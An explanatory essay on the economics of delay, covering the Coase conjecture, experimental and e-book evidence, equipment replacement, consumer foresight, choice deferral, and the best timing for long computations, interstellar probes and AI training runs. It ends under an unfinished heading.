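Kahn (1986) showed in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* that if the cost of each extra unit rises with output, a seller who cannot commit in advance spreads sales out over time. But the seller eventually supplies as much as a competitive market would, so buyers who wait long enough get the low price.

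McAfee and Wiseman get a stronger result by letting the seller choose how much capacity to build. The owner of all American land, for example, would need to hire and train a huge number of agents to sell it in a day. Near the end of the sale, when few buyers remain, more capacity isn't worth its cost. Buyers work backwards from this and conclude that the seller won't expand earlier either. They therefore expect the price to fall slowly, and the eager ones pay more to have the good sooner. The seller then earns at least 29.8% of the full monopoly profit, or about 7.5 of the 25 in the example. This holds for any capacity cost above zero, however small, whereas in Kahn's model profits approach zero as the extra cost of speed does.

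The conjecture is also weaker when the good wears out, because customers eventually have to come back for a replacement. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, found that Coase's outcome is then only one of many possible equilibria, and the seller makes a profit in others.

A seller with many different goods can also avoid this problem by selling them as a bundle. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a buyer who values each good at either a low or a high amount, independently of the others. Suppose there are 100 goods, each equally likely to be worth 50 or 150 to the buyer. The seller can't guess the value of any one good, but the average will probably be between 90 and 110. Most buyers will therefore accept a price for the bundle slightly below its expected value. If the number of goods grows fast enough relative to the buyer's and seller's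 patience, the seller gets almost the entire value. If the seller can instead revise prices often enough relative to the number of goods, the price per good falls to the low value, as Coase's argument implies. The seller would lose the advantage of bundling by negotiating over each good separately, because that advantage depends on setting a price for the total value.

### Buyers who can go elsewhere

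A buyer who is waiting for one seller's price to fall often has an alternative, such as a different book or a similar machine from another shop. Economists call this an *outside option*. Board and Pycia (2014) proved in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* that it can let the seller keep the monopoly price forever, even though it might seem to force the seller to charge less.

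Suppose every buyer has an alternative worth 50 and a discount factor of 0.8. In any group of buyers who wait, one has the least to gain from the good. The seller will never set a price so low that this buyer gains more than 50, because everyone in the group would already accept a slightly higher price. Waiting therefore gets this buyer at most 50 next period, which is worth 40 today, so it is better to take the alternative now. Once that buyer leaves, the same reasoning applies to each remaining buyer in turn, so nobody waits.

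The seller then has no reason to cut the price, because the reluctant buyers leave first. In Coase's argument, they remain after the eager buyers have left. With values from 50 to 400, as in the example from Chang and colleagues, the seller charges 175 in every period. Buyers with values above 225 pay it, and the rest take the alternative. The seller earns 87.5, more than the 76 that a seller without commitment earns when buyers have no alternative. The result holds for any alternative worth more than nothing, provided that every buyer has one and that taking it ends the negotiation for good.

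This argument depends on who makes the offers. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that if buyers could take the alternative before the negotiation began, and already knew their own values, none of them would start negotiating. Many other outcomes become possible if buyers can make offers too, or if some buyers have no alternative. In Fanning's model, both sides can name a price, and there is a tiny chance that either is too stubborn to change it. In the version published in *Econometrica* (2026), the seller can't charge more than the lowest outside option or half of the lowest buyer's value, whichever is larger. With the numbers above, that limit would be about 50 instead of 175, though buyers would still accept or leave at once.

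An outside option gives a buyer a reason not to wait, even if the price will fall. A buyer who waits for the lower price also puts off taking the outside option, so they lose something by waiting whichever one they eventually choose.

### Tests in the laboratory

Early experiments mostly contradicted Coase. In Reynolds (2000), *Durable-goods monopoly*, a seller faced one or five buyers for one, two or six trading rounds. Sellers with more rounds ahead of them opened with higher prices, when according to the theory they should have opened with lower ones. Average prices still stayed below the monopoly price. Many buyers held off buying, and prices tended to fall from round to round.

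*Durable Goods, Coasian Dynamics, and Uncertainty* (Cason and Sharma, 2001) found more support for the theory. Each seller faced two buyers, usually one with a high value and one with a low value. The median opening price was close to the theoretical one and well below the monopoly price. But buyers held back more than the theory predicts, so trading took longer. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), reviewing these results in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, add that only one of the two versions of the experiment showed lower opening prices when the game was more likely to continue.

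Fanning and Kloosterman suspected that concerns about fairness had distorted such experiments. A seller who hates to let an eager buyer have a bargain may refuse to cut the price, and other sellers can profit by pretending to feel the same. In their own experiment, 236 students played in pairs. One student proposed how to divide 100 chips, and the other accepted or waited for a new proposal, while the chips lost 5% of their value each round. The hidden information was how much the responder cared about fairness. A responder who refuses an unequal split might be someone who will accept only an equal one, so the proposer should offer more next time. Knowing this, even responders who care only about money should hold out.

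More than 92% of the final divisions were within 10% of an equal split in money. When the chips were worth three times as much to the proposer, responders earned 52% more than in a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and proposers earned 28% less. This is good evidence that people can follow Coase's reasoning, but an equal split is an obvious target for both sides, whereas a buyer waiting for a discount usually doesn't know how low the seller can go.

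Buehler and colleagues tested the effect of price commitment in 1,410 pairs of buyers and sellers, each lasting up to ten periods. Each seller had to fix the whole price path at the start in five pairings and could change the price along the way in five others. When the good was for sale, sellers did not earn significantly less without commitment. Even with commitment, only 16% of them kept the price high throughout, and on average they left about 30% of the available gains to buyers. When sellers could change the price, 72% of high-value buyers turned down high prices to wait for lower ones.

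Chang and colleagues tested the effect of an outside option. Buyers valued the good at 50 to 400. After each refused offer, the negotiation had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for either side. In some sessions, buyers could instead leave the negotiation and receive 50 or 60.

| | Theory, no option | Observed, no option | Theory, with option | Observed, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 122 | 237 | 170–175 | 202 |
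| Seller's average profit | 76 | 78 | 83–88 | 63 |

The outside option lowered the seller's profit instead of raising it. Low-value buyers tended to leave at once, as Board and Pycia's argument requires, but sellers didn't seem to draw the right conclusion from this. After a refusal, they cut the price by far more than the 12.5 to 15 consistent with the theory. A seller who opened at 200 typically cut it by about 43. Given such large cuts, many buyers were right to wait. In a version with only one offer, sellers charged 167 on average, close to the best price of 175, so their mistake came from the repeated bargaining rather than a poor grasp of prices.

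### The prices of e-books

The economists Tim Groseclose and Alex Tabarrok tested the conjecture in a real market in *A Test of the Coase Conjecture Using Prices of Electronic Books* (2026). E-books should suit Coase's argument well because they last, cost little to supply, and are hard to resell, and because sellers can change their prices quickly. Groseclose and Tabarrok estimated the cost of supplying an e-book from the prices of e-books that are out of copyright, which any publisher can sell.

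If Coase was right, prices should fall to that cost almost immediately, and nearly everyone who wants the book should buy it in the first period. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* that prices instead started well above cost and sometimes rose, and that sales continued over many periods.

Groseclose and Tabarrok rule out rising production costs as the reason. They also rule out an argument from *Pacman Refutes the Coase Conjecture* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1988), which depends on a limited number of buyers. In this argument, the seller refuses to cut the price until the most eager buyer has bought, so that buyer gains nothing by waiting. The seller can then charge each buyer in turn almost the most they would pay, like Pac-Man eating one dot after another.

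Tabarrok and Groseclose disagree about what remains. Tabarrok thinks sellers can commit to a price, since firms regularly keep promises to workers and suppliers, and a seller who gives in to the temptation to cut its price doesn't get the extra profit because buyers expect the cut. Groseclose objects that this is more an intuition than a worked-out theory. He prefers Board and Pycia's explanation, because a reader who doesn't buy a book today can choose another one, rent the film or go to the library, and may never come back.

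Tabarrok's explanation seems somewhat more likely. A publisher that sells thousands of titles has a good reason to hold its prices, since cutting one quickly would teach readers to wait for the next cut. Groseclose's explanation requires sellers to follow a chain of reasoning that the students selling in Chang and colleagues' experiment failed to follow, though professional publishers may do better. Neither explanation accounts for all of the data. If everyone is already in the market and the price is fixed, whether by a promise or by outside options, people should buy on the first day or not at all. But books keep selling long after that, which suggests that new readers keep arriving, and the basic versions of all these theories leave them out.

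### When a buyer should wait

Patience brings a lower price only if the seller can't, or won't, commit to the current one. Suppose a good costs 50 today and may cost 40 next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer who values it at 60 gains 10 by buying now. Waiting is worth 18 if the price falls and 9 if it doesn't, so the buyer should wait if the chance of a cut is above 11%. For a buyer who values the good at 90, the chance has to be above 44%. In general, waiting is better if the chance of a cut exceeds

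(1 − d) × (value − price) / (d × size of the cut)

A buyer should consider a price cut less likely if the seller has promised to refund the difference after a cut, has long kept prices steady or has limited stock. Unsold goods and frequent past discounts should make a cut seem more likely. Holding out is less useful when the seller's costs set the price. For example, customers who refuse to buy laptops next year won't do much to lower the cost of memory chips.

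A buyer who holds out for a lower price also risks losing the deal. In Chang and colleagues' sessions without an outside option, 47% of the negotiations ended by chance after a refusal, and neither side got anything. That is a large risk to take for a better offer, though some of those buyers valued the item so little that they could never have accepted the opening price.

Buyers in Coase's argument don't wait forever. In the example with values from 0 to 100, everyone who values the good at all eventually buys it. A buyer who values it at 10 waits eight years if the price changes yearly, but only 136 days if it changes daily. The most eager buyers buy at once in both cases, and they too pay less because the seller knows they could wait. If the seller commits to a price of 50, buyers who value the good at less than that never buy it, which isn't a mistake because it isn't worth 50 to them.

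Trade can slow down again if buyers wait to learn from each other, as oil companies with neighbouring land do. In the model of *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning* (2026), sales are then too few and too slow, but a seller who can commit to future prices can reduce the delay.

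## Waiting for a better product

Patient buyers can get the same product for less if the seller cuts prices over time. If they are waiting for a better product instead, an even better one is on the way by the time it arrives. By the early 1970s, economists had noticed that a firm could keep deciding to wait and never replace a machine. If technology is advancing fast, replacing the machine next year looks better than replacing it now, and the same seems true a year later.

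A buyer who always waits for the next improvement will never buy anything. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how the product improves. The case for waiting is usually stronger for a phone whose next model will have a much better battery than for a laptop that gets slightly faster every year.

### Steady improvement

Suppose a machine costs P dollars and doesn't wear out. Each year's model provides a service worth g dollars a year more than the previous model's, at the same price. An owner who buys a new machine every T years spends P/T per year on machines. The owner also loses some service by using an outdated one. This lag behind the newest model starts at zero, reaches gT dollars a year just before the next purchase, and averages gT/2. The total yearly cost is

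C(T) = P/T + gT/2

Buying less often saves money but increases the average lag. The total is lowest where its slope, −P/T² + g/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2P/g)

If the machine costs 1,000 dollars and g is 100, the best replacement interval is √20 years, or about 4.5. An owner who never replaces the machine pays nothing more, but after 20 years loses out on service worth 2,000 dollars a year.

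The argument for waiting forever fails because the cost of delay grows. In this example, the best schedule costs an average of 447 dollars a year. Keeping the old machine for another year delays the whole schedule by a year, which saves 447 dollars but costs that year's lag. One year after the last purchase, the lag is only 100 dollars, so the owner should wait until it passes 447 dollars, after four and a half years, and then buy. Someone with no machine is behind by the full value of the newest one and should buy at once if that value is more than 447 dollars a year.

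| Yearly improvement g | Best interval | Lag at replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dollars | 8.9 years | 224 dollars a year |
| 100 dollars | 4.5 years | 447 dollars a year |
| 400 dollars | 2.2 years | 894 dollars a year |

Faster progress makes a larger lag worth tolerating, but the machine also reaches that lag sooner, so the owner replaces it more often. The timing doesn't have to be exact. In the example, replacing the machine every three years costs 483 dollars a year and replacing it every six years costs 467, compared with 447 at the best interval. Discounting also has little effect on the best interval, which is 4.6 years at a discount rate of 5% a year and 5.0 years at 15%.

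*Optimal Equipment Replacement and Scrapping Under Improving Technology* (Bitros, Hritonenko and Yatsenko, 2010) studies a firm whose newer machines are more productive by a constant percentage each year. It arrives at the same square root when progress is slow and machine prices rise at the same rate as a new machine's earnings. If earnings rise faster than prices, the firm replaces its machines increasingly often. If prices rise faster, the intervals lengthen until the firm rightly stops replacing machines for good, because a new one would cost more than it could ever add.

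A single price rise has a much smaller effect. If the 15.7% increase IDC expects in PC prices were permanent, and PCs kept improving by the same amount each year, the best replacement interval would be about 8% longer. An owner who used to replace a computer every 4.5 years would then keep it for 4.8 years.

Bitros and colleagues also consider a firm that will close on a known date. Near the end, it stops buying machines because a new one wouldn't have time to pay for itself. In the example above, an owner whose machine provides 447 dollars less service a year than a new one, and who needs a machine for only two more years, would gain less than 900 dollars of service by replacing it, which is less than the 1,000 dollars a new one costs.

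### When faster progress means buying less often

One well-known result seems to contradict the square-root formula. *A Paradox in Equipment Replacement under Technological Improvement* (Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith, 2001) assumes that all the costs of buying, running and maintaining machines fall by a constant factor each period, and finds that the faster they fall, the longer the owner should keep each machine.

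Suppose a machine costs 1,000 dollars to buy. Running it costs nothing in the first year, 100 dollars in the second, 200 in the third, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no technological progress, the owner should replace it every five years. If all costs halve every year, the best interval is seven years.

The difference is whether owners of old machines also benefit from progress. In this model, the running costs of old machines fall along with those of new ones, as they might if electricity and repairs became cheaper. A new machine is better than an old one only because it is younger. Progress reduces every future expense, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so the owner gains by delaying the next purchase. In the square-root model, an owner gets the improvement only by buying the new machine.

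A buyer can ask whether the machine they already have will improve too. When progress speeds up, they have less reason to replace an old phone if it gets most new features through software updates, and more reason if each improvement requires new hardware.

### An expected jump

Suppose a new phone is worth 300 dollars a year more to a buyer than their old one, after subtracting a yearly share of its price. The next model will cost the same and be worth another 60 dollars a year. Either phone would last four years.

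Waiting for the next model loses 25 dollars of use per month. The better phone then provides an extra 240 dollars over its life, so waiting is worthwhile if the new model arrives within 9.6 months. In general, if s is the yearly gain from the current product, j the extra yearly gain from the next one, and N its life in years, the buyer should wait if the next product will arrive in less than

j × N / s

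years. A buyer whose old phone is broken, and who would gain 1,200 dollars a year from any working phone, should wait at most 2.4 months for the same improvement.

*Equipment Replacement Behavior Under Innovative Technological Advances* (Kusaka and Suzuki, 1990) studies firms that expect a major advance while existing equipment improves gradually. A firm should postpone replacement if the advance is near. If it's far off, the firm should replace its old equipment with a similar product in the meantime.

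Buyers often don't know when, or whether, the better product will come. Suppose the phone buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is working on the new model. If it is, the release has a hazard rate of 2 per year, which means an average wait of six months. If it isn't, the model will never appear. Waiting costs 300 dollars a year, and the buyer would gain 240 dollars from a release, so the buyer should wait as long as the expected hazard rate is above 300/240, or 1.25 per year.

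The expected hazard rate is at first 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and the buyer should wait. But every week without a release makes it less likely that the model exists. After a little over five months, the rate has fallen to 1.25. The buyer should then buy the phone they were right to turn down at the start, even though neither the phone nor its price has changed.

In *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), the economists Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman found this effect in a more general model. A firm expects a series of innovations and revises its expectations as time passes since the last one. It adopts the best available technology once its own lags far enough behind. If no innovation appears for a while, buying a technology the firm has already passed over may become profitable.

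### How far behind is too far?

Nathan Rosenberg, an economist who studied the history of technology, argued in 1976 that expectations of further improvement could explain why firms are slow to adopt machines that are clearly better than their own. A machine bought today will lose value when a better one appears, so the faster a firm expects machines to improve, the more reason it has to wait.

Balcer and Lippman claimed to have proved a general version of this idea, that a firm should always tolerate a larger lag when it expects faster progress. This holds in the square-root model, where the threshold is √(2Pg). But Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and gave a numerical counterexample. The firm should still wait until its lag reaches a threshold, but faster progress doesn't always raise that threshold.

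Models of a single breakthrough also give conflicting results. Cheevaprawatdomrong and Smith describe two models by the same pair of researchers. In one, a firm becomes more likely to keep its old machine as the breakthrough becomes more probable, but in the other it may replace the machine earlier.

Rosenberg's argument has some support from data on firms. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) modeled how firms decide whether to adopt a technology when they expect the best one to improve, tested the model's predictions, and found evidence that expected improvements influence adoption. But a higher threshold doesn't mean slower adoption in the long run. In the table above, the firm facing the fastest progress tolerates four times the lag of the firm facing the slowest, but also buys four times as often.

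### The Osborne effect

A company that announces a better product too early may stop customers from buying its current one. This is called the Osborne effect, after the Osborne Computer Corporation. In 1981 the company launched the Osborne 1, an early portable computer that cost 1,795 dollars and sold very well. In the usual version of the story, the founder, Adam Osborne, began describing improved models in early 1983, before they were ready to ship. Dealers cancelled their orders for the old model, the company ran out of cash, and it filed for bankruptcy in September 1983.

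The phone calculation shows why this could happen. An announcement can give buyers an expected date for a product they had only vaguely hoped for, and everyone who would wait that long stops buying the current one. The seller still has to pay its staff and suppliers in the meantime. A large company can survive a few months of low sales, but a young one that funds its growth from current sales may not.

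The announcement probably did not ruin Osborne by itself. The rival Kaypro II cost less and had a much larger screen than the Osborne 1, and more buyers were choosing IBM-compatible computers. According to one account, the company also made the costly mistake of spending around $2 million on parts to turn about $150,000 worth of old circuit boards into complete computers, because the manager who found the boards did not want to waste them.

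These causes are hard to separate. A customer who didn't buy an Osborne 1 in the spring of 1983 may have been waiting for the next model, or may have bought a Kaypro. The story shows that an early announcement can be dangerous, but it's weak evidence of how many customers wait.

### How far ahead buyers look

Sales figures have the same problem on a larger scale, because people who are waiting for a better product and people who don't want one both show up as missing sales. To estimate how much of the change in sales comes from waiting, economists usually build a model in which each consumer compares buying now with the value of being able to buy later.

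*Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods* (Gowrisankaran and Rysman, 2012) applied such a model to digital camcorders, which were quickly becoming cheaper and better. It used data on camcorder prices, sales and features over time. Consumers in the model differ in their tastes and can buy again when better models appear. If all camcorder prices change temporarily, the effect on sales over a year is about 25% smaller than over the first month, so roughly a quarter of the sales lost in a month of high prices come back within the year.

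This estimate depends on the assumption that consumers have rational expectations, meaning their forecasts aren't systematically wrong. It measures how much timing would matter to such consumers, but doesn't test whether real consumers look ahead.

Testing whether buyers look ahead requires something that changes a product's future value without changing what buyers pay or get today. New editions of college textbooks do this. A student who buys a new textbook for 100 dollars can usually sell it back to the college bookstore for 50 dollars at the end of the semester. If the publisher releases a new edition before then, the old one is worth almost nothing. A student who looks ahead should therefore be less willing to buy a new textbook when a revision is likely.

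Chevalier and Goolsbee (2005), in *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking?*, tested this with American data on economics, biology and psychology textbooks from 1997 to 2001. They compared the number of students assigned each book with the number of copies sold. New textbooks cost about the same throughout the life of an edition, but in their data the chance of a revision was zero in the first year, peaked at 18% per semester after two and a half years, and fell again after three.

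A 1% higher price reduced sales by 0.9% when there was no chance of a revision and by 3.7% when a revision was certain. Price sensitivity rose and fell with the chance of a revision, so a growing supply of second-hand copies can't easily explain the pattern.

Chevalier and Goolsbee also estimated how much weight students give to the expected resale price. Students who ignored the future would give it a weight of zero. If a book resells for 50% to 75% of its price, students with an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year should give the resale price a weight between 0.49 and 0.73. Much more impatient students, with discount rates of 40% to 65%, would give it a weight between 0.3 and 0.58. The main estimate was 0.77, which fits ordinary discount rates and rules out the much higher ones. For books costing more than 40 dollars, the estimate was 0.52, which fits either group. The 2009 version of their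 paper added the prices of used books on Amazon, which also suggested that buyers look ahead.

However, the students looked only a few months ahead, and they couldn't usefully wait because they needed the books for that term's courses. The results show that ordinary buyers can anticipate a new model and react sensibly to it, but they don't show whether buyers would give up months of use to get it.

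*Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2018) examines solar panels, a purchase that households could postpone. Between 2006 and 2012, the government of Flanders, in northern Belgium, promoted the panels mainly by guaranteeing payments for the electricity they would produce. In 2006, it promised new adopters 450 euros per megawatt-hour for 20 years. By the end of 2012, it promised new adopters only 90 euros for 10 years. The government announced most of the changes in advance, and they applied only to new installations.

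These changes altered the future income from solar panels separately from the price of installing them. De Groote and Verboven could therefore estimate how households weighed that income against the price, while allowing that some might be waiting for cheaper or better panels. They compared the share of households adopting in one month with prices and adoption in the next, so they didn't need a full forecast of how panels and subsidies would develop, which would be hard to make for such a new technology.

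A study of solar panel subsidies in Flanders found that households discounted the future income from their panels at a real interest rate of about 15% a year, when the market rate was about 3%. A medium-sized system of 4 kilowatts produces about 3.4 megawatt-hours a year there, which earned 1,530 euros a year in guaranteed payments under the original terms. Ignoring inflation, 20 years of these payments are worth about 22,800 euros at an interest rate of 3%, but only 9,600 at 15%. Across the whole program, households were willing to pay only about half a euro upfront for each euro of future benefits.

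The government could have saved 1.9 billion euros, or 51% of what it spent, by paying households when they installed the panels. That is more than 700 euros for every household in Flanders, although only 8.3% had panels by the end of the program.

A high discount rate affects the timing of a purchase in two opposite ways. Solar panels pay off over many years, so impatient households value them less and are slower to buy. But impatient households also care less about the better panels they could get by waiting. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the gain from buying grows by more than the annual discount rate, which might be 15% for an impatient household and 3% for a patient one. So impatient households that don't buy are less likely than patient ones to be waiting for a better model, and more likely to think the current one isn't worth its price.

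De Groote and Verboven note that the 15% may partly reflect distrust rather than impatience. A household that cares about the future may still discount later payments because it doubts that the government will keep making them for 20 years.

*Durable Goods Adoption and the Consumer Discount Factor* reports a similar finding about books in Norway, and distrust of a government's promise can't explain it. The paper uses a change in the country's rules on fixed book prices, which altered what readers could expect about future price cuts. Readers were much more impatient than the real interest rate would suggest. This estimate assumes that the change took readers by surprise, and it may be wrong if they saw the change coming.

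These studies suggest that buyers look ahead, but often not very far. Students predicted the next few months well, perhaps because they had already seen bookstores refuse old editions. Households that bought solar panels had no such experience and had to judge payments up to 20 years away. The evidence doesn't show whether the long delay, inexperience or distrust matters most.

### Waiting without a better prospect

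People also postpone purchases when they aren't waiting for any particular improvement. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine that they wanted a CD player and were passing a shop with a one-day sale. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the models. One group was offered only a popular Sony player for 99 dollars, well below its usual price. A second group was offered the same Sony and a top-of-the-range Aiwa player for 169 dollars, also a bargain. A third group was offered the Sony and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of 105 dollars.

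| Players on offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony only | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony and a good Aiwa | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony and an inferior Aiwa | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a second attractive player made more people wait, even though the Sony was still available at the same price, while adding an unattractive one made fewer people wait. Tversky and Shafir argue that people look for a reason to choose one option over another. Buying the Sony is easy to justify when the alternative is a worse player that costs more, but choosing between a cheap player and a better one is harder, so people put off the decision.

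Some of this waiting may be sensible. Someone who sees two good but very different CD players may realize how little they know about CD players, and learning more could help them choose. In investment theory terms, the second player may have raised the option value of waiting.

Another experiment by Tversky and Shafir, in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), makes that explanation harder to apply. Students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and been offered a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable 5 dollars to keep the offer open for two days. Of the students told that they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told that they had failed. But among students told that they would not learn the result until after the offer ended, only 32% bought at once, and 61% paid the 5 dollars so that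 they could decide once they knew it.

Most students would apparently have made the same choice whether they passed or failed, so the information had no option value for many of them, yet they still paid to wait for it. Tversky and Shafir suggest that students who pass see the holiday as a reward, those who fail see it as a consolation, and those who don't yet know have no clear reason to go. Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with online participants in *Revisiting Tversky and Shafir's (1992) Disjunction Effect* (2021) and found an effect of about the same size.

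In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), the marketing researcher Ravi Dhar found that people were more likely to put off choosing when the options were similarly attractive than when one was clearly better. Yet people have less reason to delay when two products are almost equally good, because picking the wrong one hardly matters. They may lose more by spending another month on the decision than by choosing the slightly worse product.

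A second option can also make people less likely to wait, as Daniel Mochon's *Single-Option Aversion* (2013) found with DVD players. When participants saw only a Sony player, 9% wanted to buy it, and when they saw only a Philips player, 10% did. When they saw both, 32% chose the Sony and 34% the Philips. People who see only one product may want to keep searching until they have something to compare it with. In Tversky and Shafir's experiment, the sale price may have given participants that comparison, since they knew it was well below normal.

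Research on *choice overload*, the idea that too many options discourage people from choosing, has also had mixed results. In the best-known experiment, reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a food shop. Of the customers who stopped, 30% bought jam when the table displayed six kinds, compared with 3% when it displayed 24.

Later studies often failed to find that having more options discourages people from choosing. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. More options discouraged choice in some experiments and encouraged it in others. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that large selections were more likely to cause problems when the options were hard to compare,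 when the task was difficult, when people didn't know what they wanted, and when they meant to choose rather than just browse.

The number of options alone is a poor guide to whether someone will put off a purchase. A buyer who knows they want a light laptop with a long battery life can choose from many models, but someone who can't decide between lightness and power may struggle to choose between just two.

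Even in Tversky and Shafir's experiment, difficult comparisons probably caused only part of the waiting. When two good CD players were on offer, 46% of people waited, but 34% waited when there was only one. Some of that 34% may have hoped for a better model, and others may not have wanted a CD player much. We can't tell which from the experiment. Shop data record real purchases, but not people's reasons for putting them off. To estimate how much real waiting is a response to better products, we would need data on both purchases and reasons. The camcorder results suggest that timing accounts for a substantial minority of the short-run change in sales when prices move, but they don't measure how many people are waiting for the next model or how many can't decide.

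## Waiting for faster tools, greater ability or a better plan

A buyer who waits for a better laptop goes without a new one in the meantime. But if they need the laptop for one very long job, waiting may get the job done sooner, because a faster machine can overtake a slower one that started earlier. An agent can also spend time improving its skills or its plan before it starts.

### The wait calculation

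Suppose a calculation would take L months on the best computer a research group can afford today, and the speed available for the same money doubles every d months. If the group waits t months before buying, the calculation takes L × 2^(−t/d) months and finishes at month

t + L × 2^(−t/d)

One more month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the calculation, at first by L × (ln 2)/d months. Waiting therefore saves time only if this is more than one month, which means that

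L > d/ln 2

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, derived this rule for computers that double in speed every 18 months. The threshold is then 26 months. A group should start any shorter calculation at once and postpone a longer one until new computers could finish it in 26 months. The best wait is

(d/ln 2) × ln(L × (ln 2)/d)

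If a job would take 60 months with current tools, a group that waits about 22 months for faster tools finishes at about month 48, a year earlier than if it had started immediately.

| Length of job today | Best wait | Finish after best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 0 | month 20 |
| 40 months | 11 months | month 37 |
| 60 months | 22 months | month 48 |
| 120 months | 40 months | month 66 |
| 240 months | 58 months | month 84 |

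Above the threshold, doubling the size of the job adds 18 months to the best wait but doesn't change the running time. Waiting always stops being worthwhile eventually, because each extra month delays the start by a full month but saves less running time than the month before. Waiting too long can erase the whole gain. A group that waits 52 months to start the 60-month job finishes no earlier than if it had started at once.

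A reader of the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams recalled running a year-long calculation in 1982 on a $100,000 computer. A $400 home computer could later do the same work in under two hours. If computers were doubling in speed every 18 months, starting in 1982 was still the right choice, because at that rate waiting gives an earlier finish only for calculations that would take more than 26 months.

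The forecast may be wrong, though. *Simulations* (2012), which gives physicists the same advice about when not to compute, warns that the 18-month doubling is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose a group with a 60-month job waits 22 months, and the doubling time turns out to be 36 months. The job then ends at month 61, slightly later than if the group hadn't waited. If computers don't get faster at all, it ends at month 82.

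AI hardware is already improving more slowly than one doubling every 18 months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that performance per dollar grows 35% a year. At that rate, it doubles every 28 months, which raises the threshold to 40 months.

The calculation also assumes that the group buys one computer and keeps it. If the group could always move the job to the newest machine at no extra cost, it should start immediately. With an 18-month doubling time, it would finish the 60-month job in 31 months.

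### Starships that overtake each other

A starship crew can't change engines on the way. Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) considers a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, which would take about 12,000 years at 150 kilometers per second. If the available speed doubles every 100 years, the threshold is a travel time of 144 years. The formula then gives a wait of 638 years and an arrival 782 years from now. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes nearly the same result from Kennedy, with 635 years of waiting and 145 of travel.

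A crew that expects a later ship to overtake it has little reason to leave, and the next crew may think the same. Kennedy called this the incentive trap. The trap ends at the best departure date, because any ship that leaves after that date will arrive after one that leaves on it. A crew that leaves then needn't fear that ordinary progress will make its journey pointless. A sudden breakthrough could still do so, but Kennedy thought one large enough to justify waiting was unlikely.

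Faster progress would bring the departure date much closer. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared vehicles from an 1804 steam locomotive, which moved at about 1 meter per second, to the Voyager 1 space probe, which moves at about 17,000 meters per second. Top speeds doubled about every 15 years over those two centuries. At that rate, waiting leads to an earlier arrival only if the trip would take more than 22 years. If a probe would take 100 years today, it should leave in 33 years and arrive in 55. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and a trend across trains, cars, planes and space probes is a weak basis for a forecast.

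The speed of light limits how much time a faster probe can save, because no probe can reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, in less than 4.3 years. Heller calculates that once a probe can travel at about 20% of the speed of light, waiting for a faster one would not get a probe there sooner.

All these calculations assume that progress continues whether or not the agent waits. That is reasonable for one research group buying one computer. But manufacturers fund the next generation of computers by selling the current one, as the Centauri Dreams reader who ran the 1982 calculation pointed out. If all their customers waited, progress would stop. The problem is worse for starships, because the people waiting for better engines would also have to develop them.

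### AI training runs

AI developers face a version of the problem with a deadline. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer that wants to do as much useful computing as possible before a fixed date T. Computing power per dollar grows at a rate g, and the developer has to keep whatever it starts with. If it starts at time S, the amount of computing it gets is proportional to

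e^(gS) × (T − S)

Per unit of delay, starting slightly later raises the speed by a fraction g and reduces the time left by a fraction 1/(T − S). The two effects balance when T − S = 1/g, so the developer should start 1/g before the deadline. This equals the threshold in the wait calculation, because speed that doubles every d months grows at a rate of g = (ln 2)/d.

Epoch AI's latest estimates are that better algorithms make computing three times as effective each year, and better hardware 1.35 times. Together these amount to a continuous growth rate of 1.4 per year, which makes the longest sensible training run 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If a developer's deadline is 24 months away, starting now gives it 24 months of computing at today's effectiveness. Waiting 15.4 months and training for the remaining 8.6 gives it the equivalent of 52 months.

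Training runs for the leading language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If this continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep the total amount of computing growing at the same pace.

The limit depends heavily on how much a developer can change during a run. Sevilla and colleagues assume that a developer can't adopt better algorithms until the next run. A commenter on *The longest training run* objected that developers routinely save partly trained models and can resume training with improved methods. A developer that can do this has less reason to postpone a run. Renting chips gives a developer more reason to wait. It doesn't need a long run to get its money's worth from rented chips, so it can wait until shortly before the deadline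 and then use a very large number of them at once.

### Projects that AI may soon do faster

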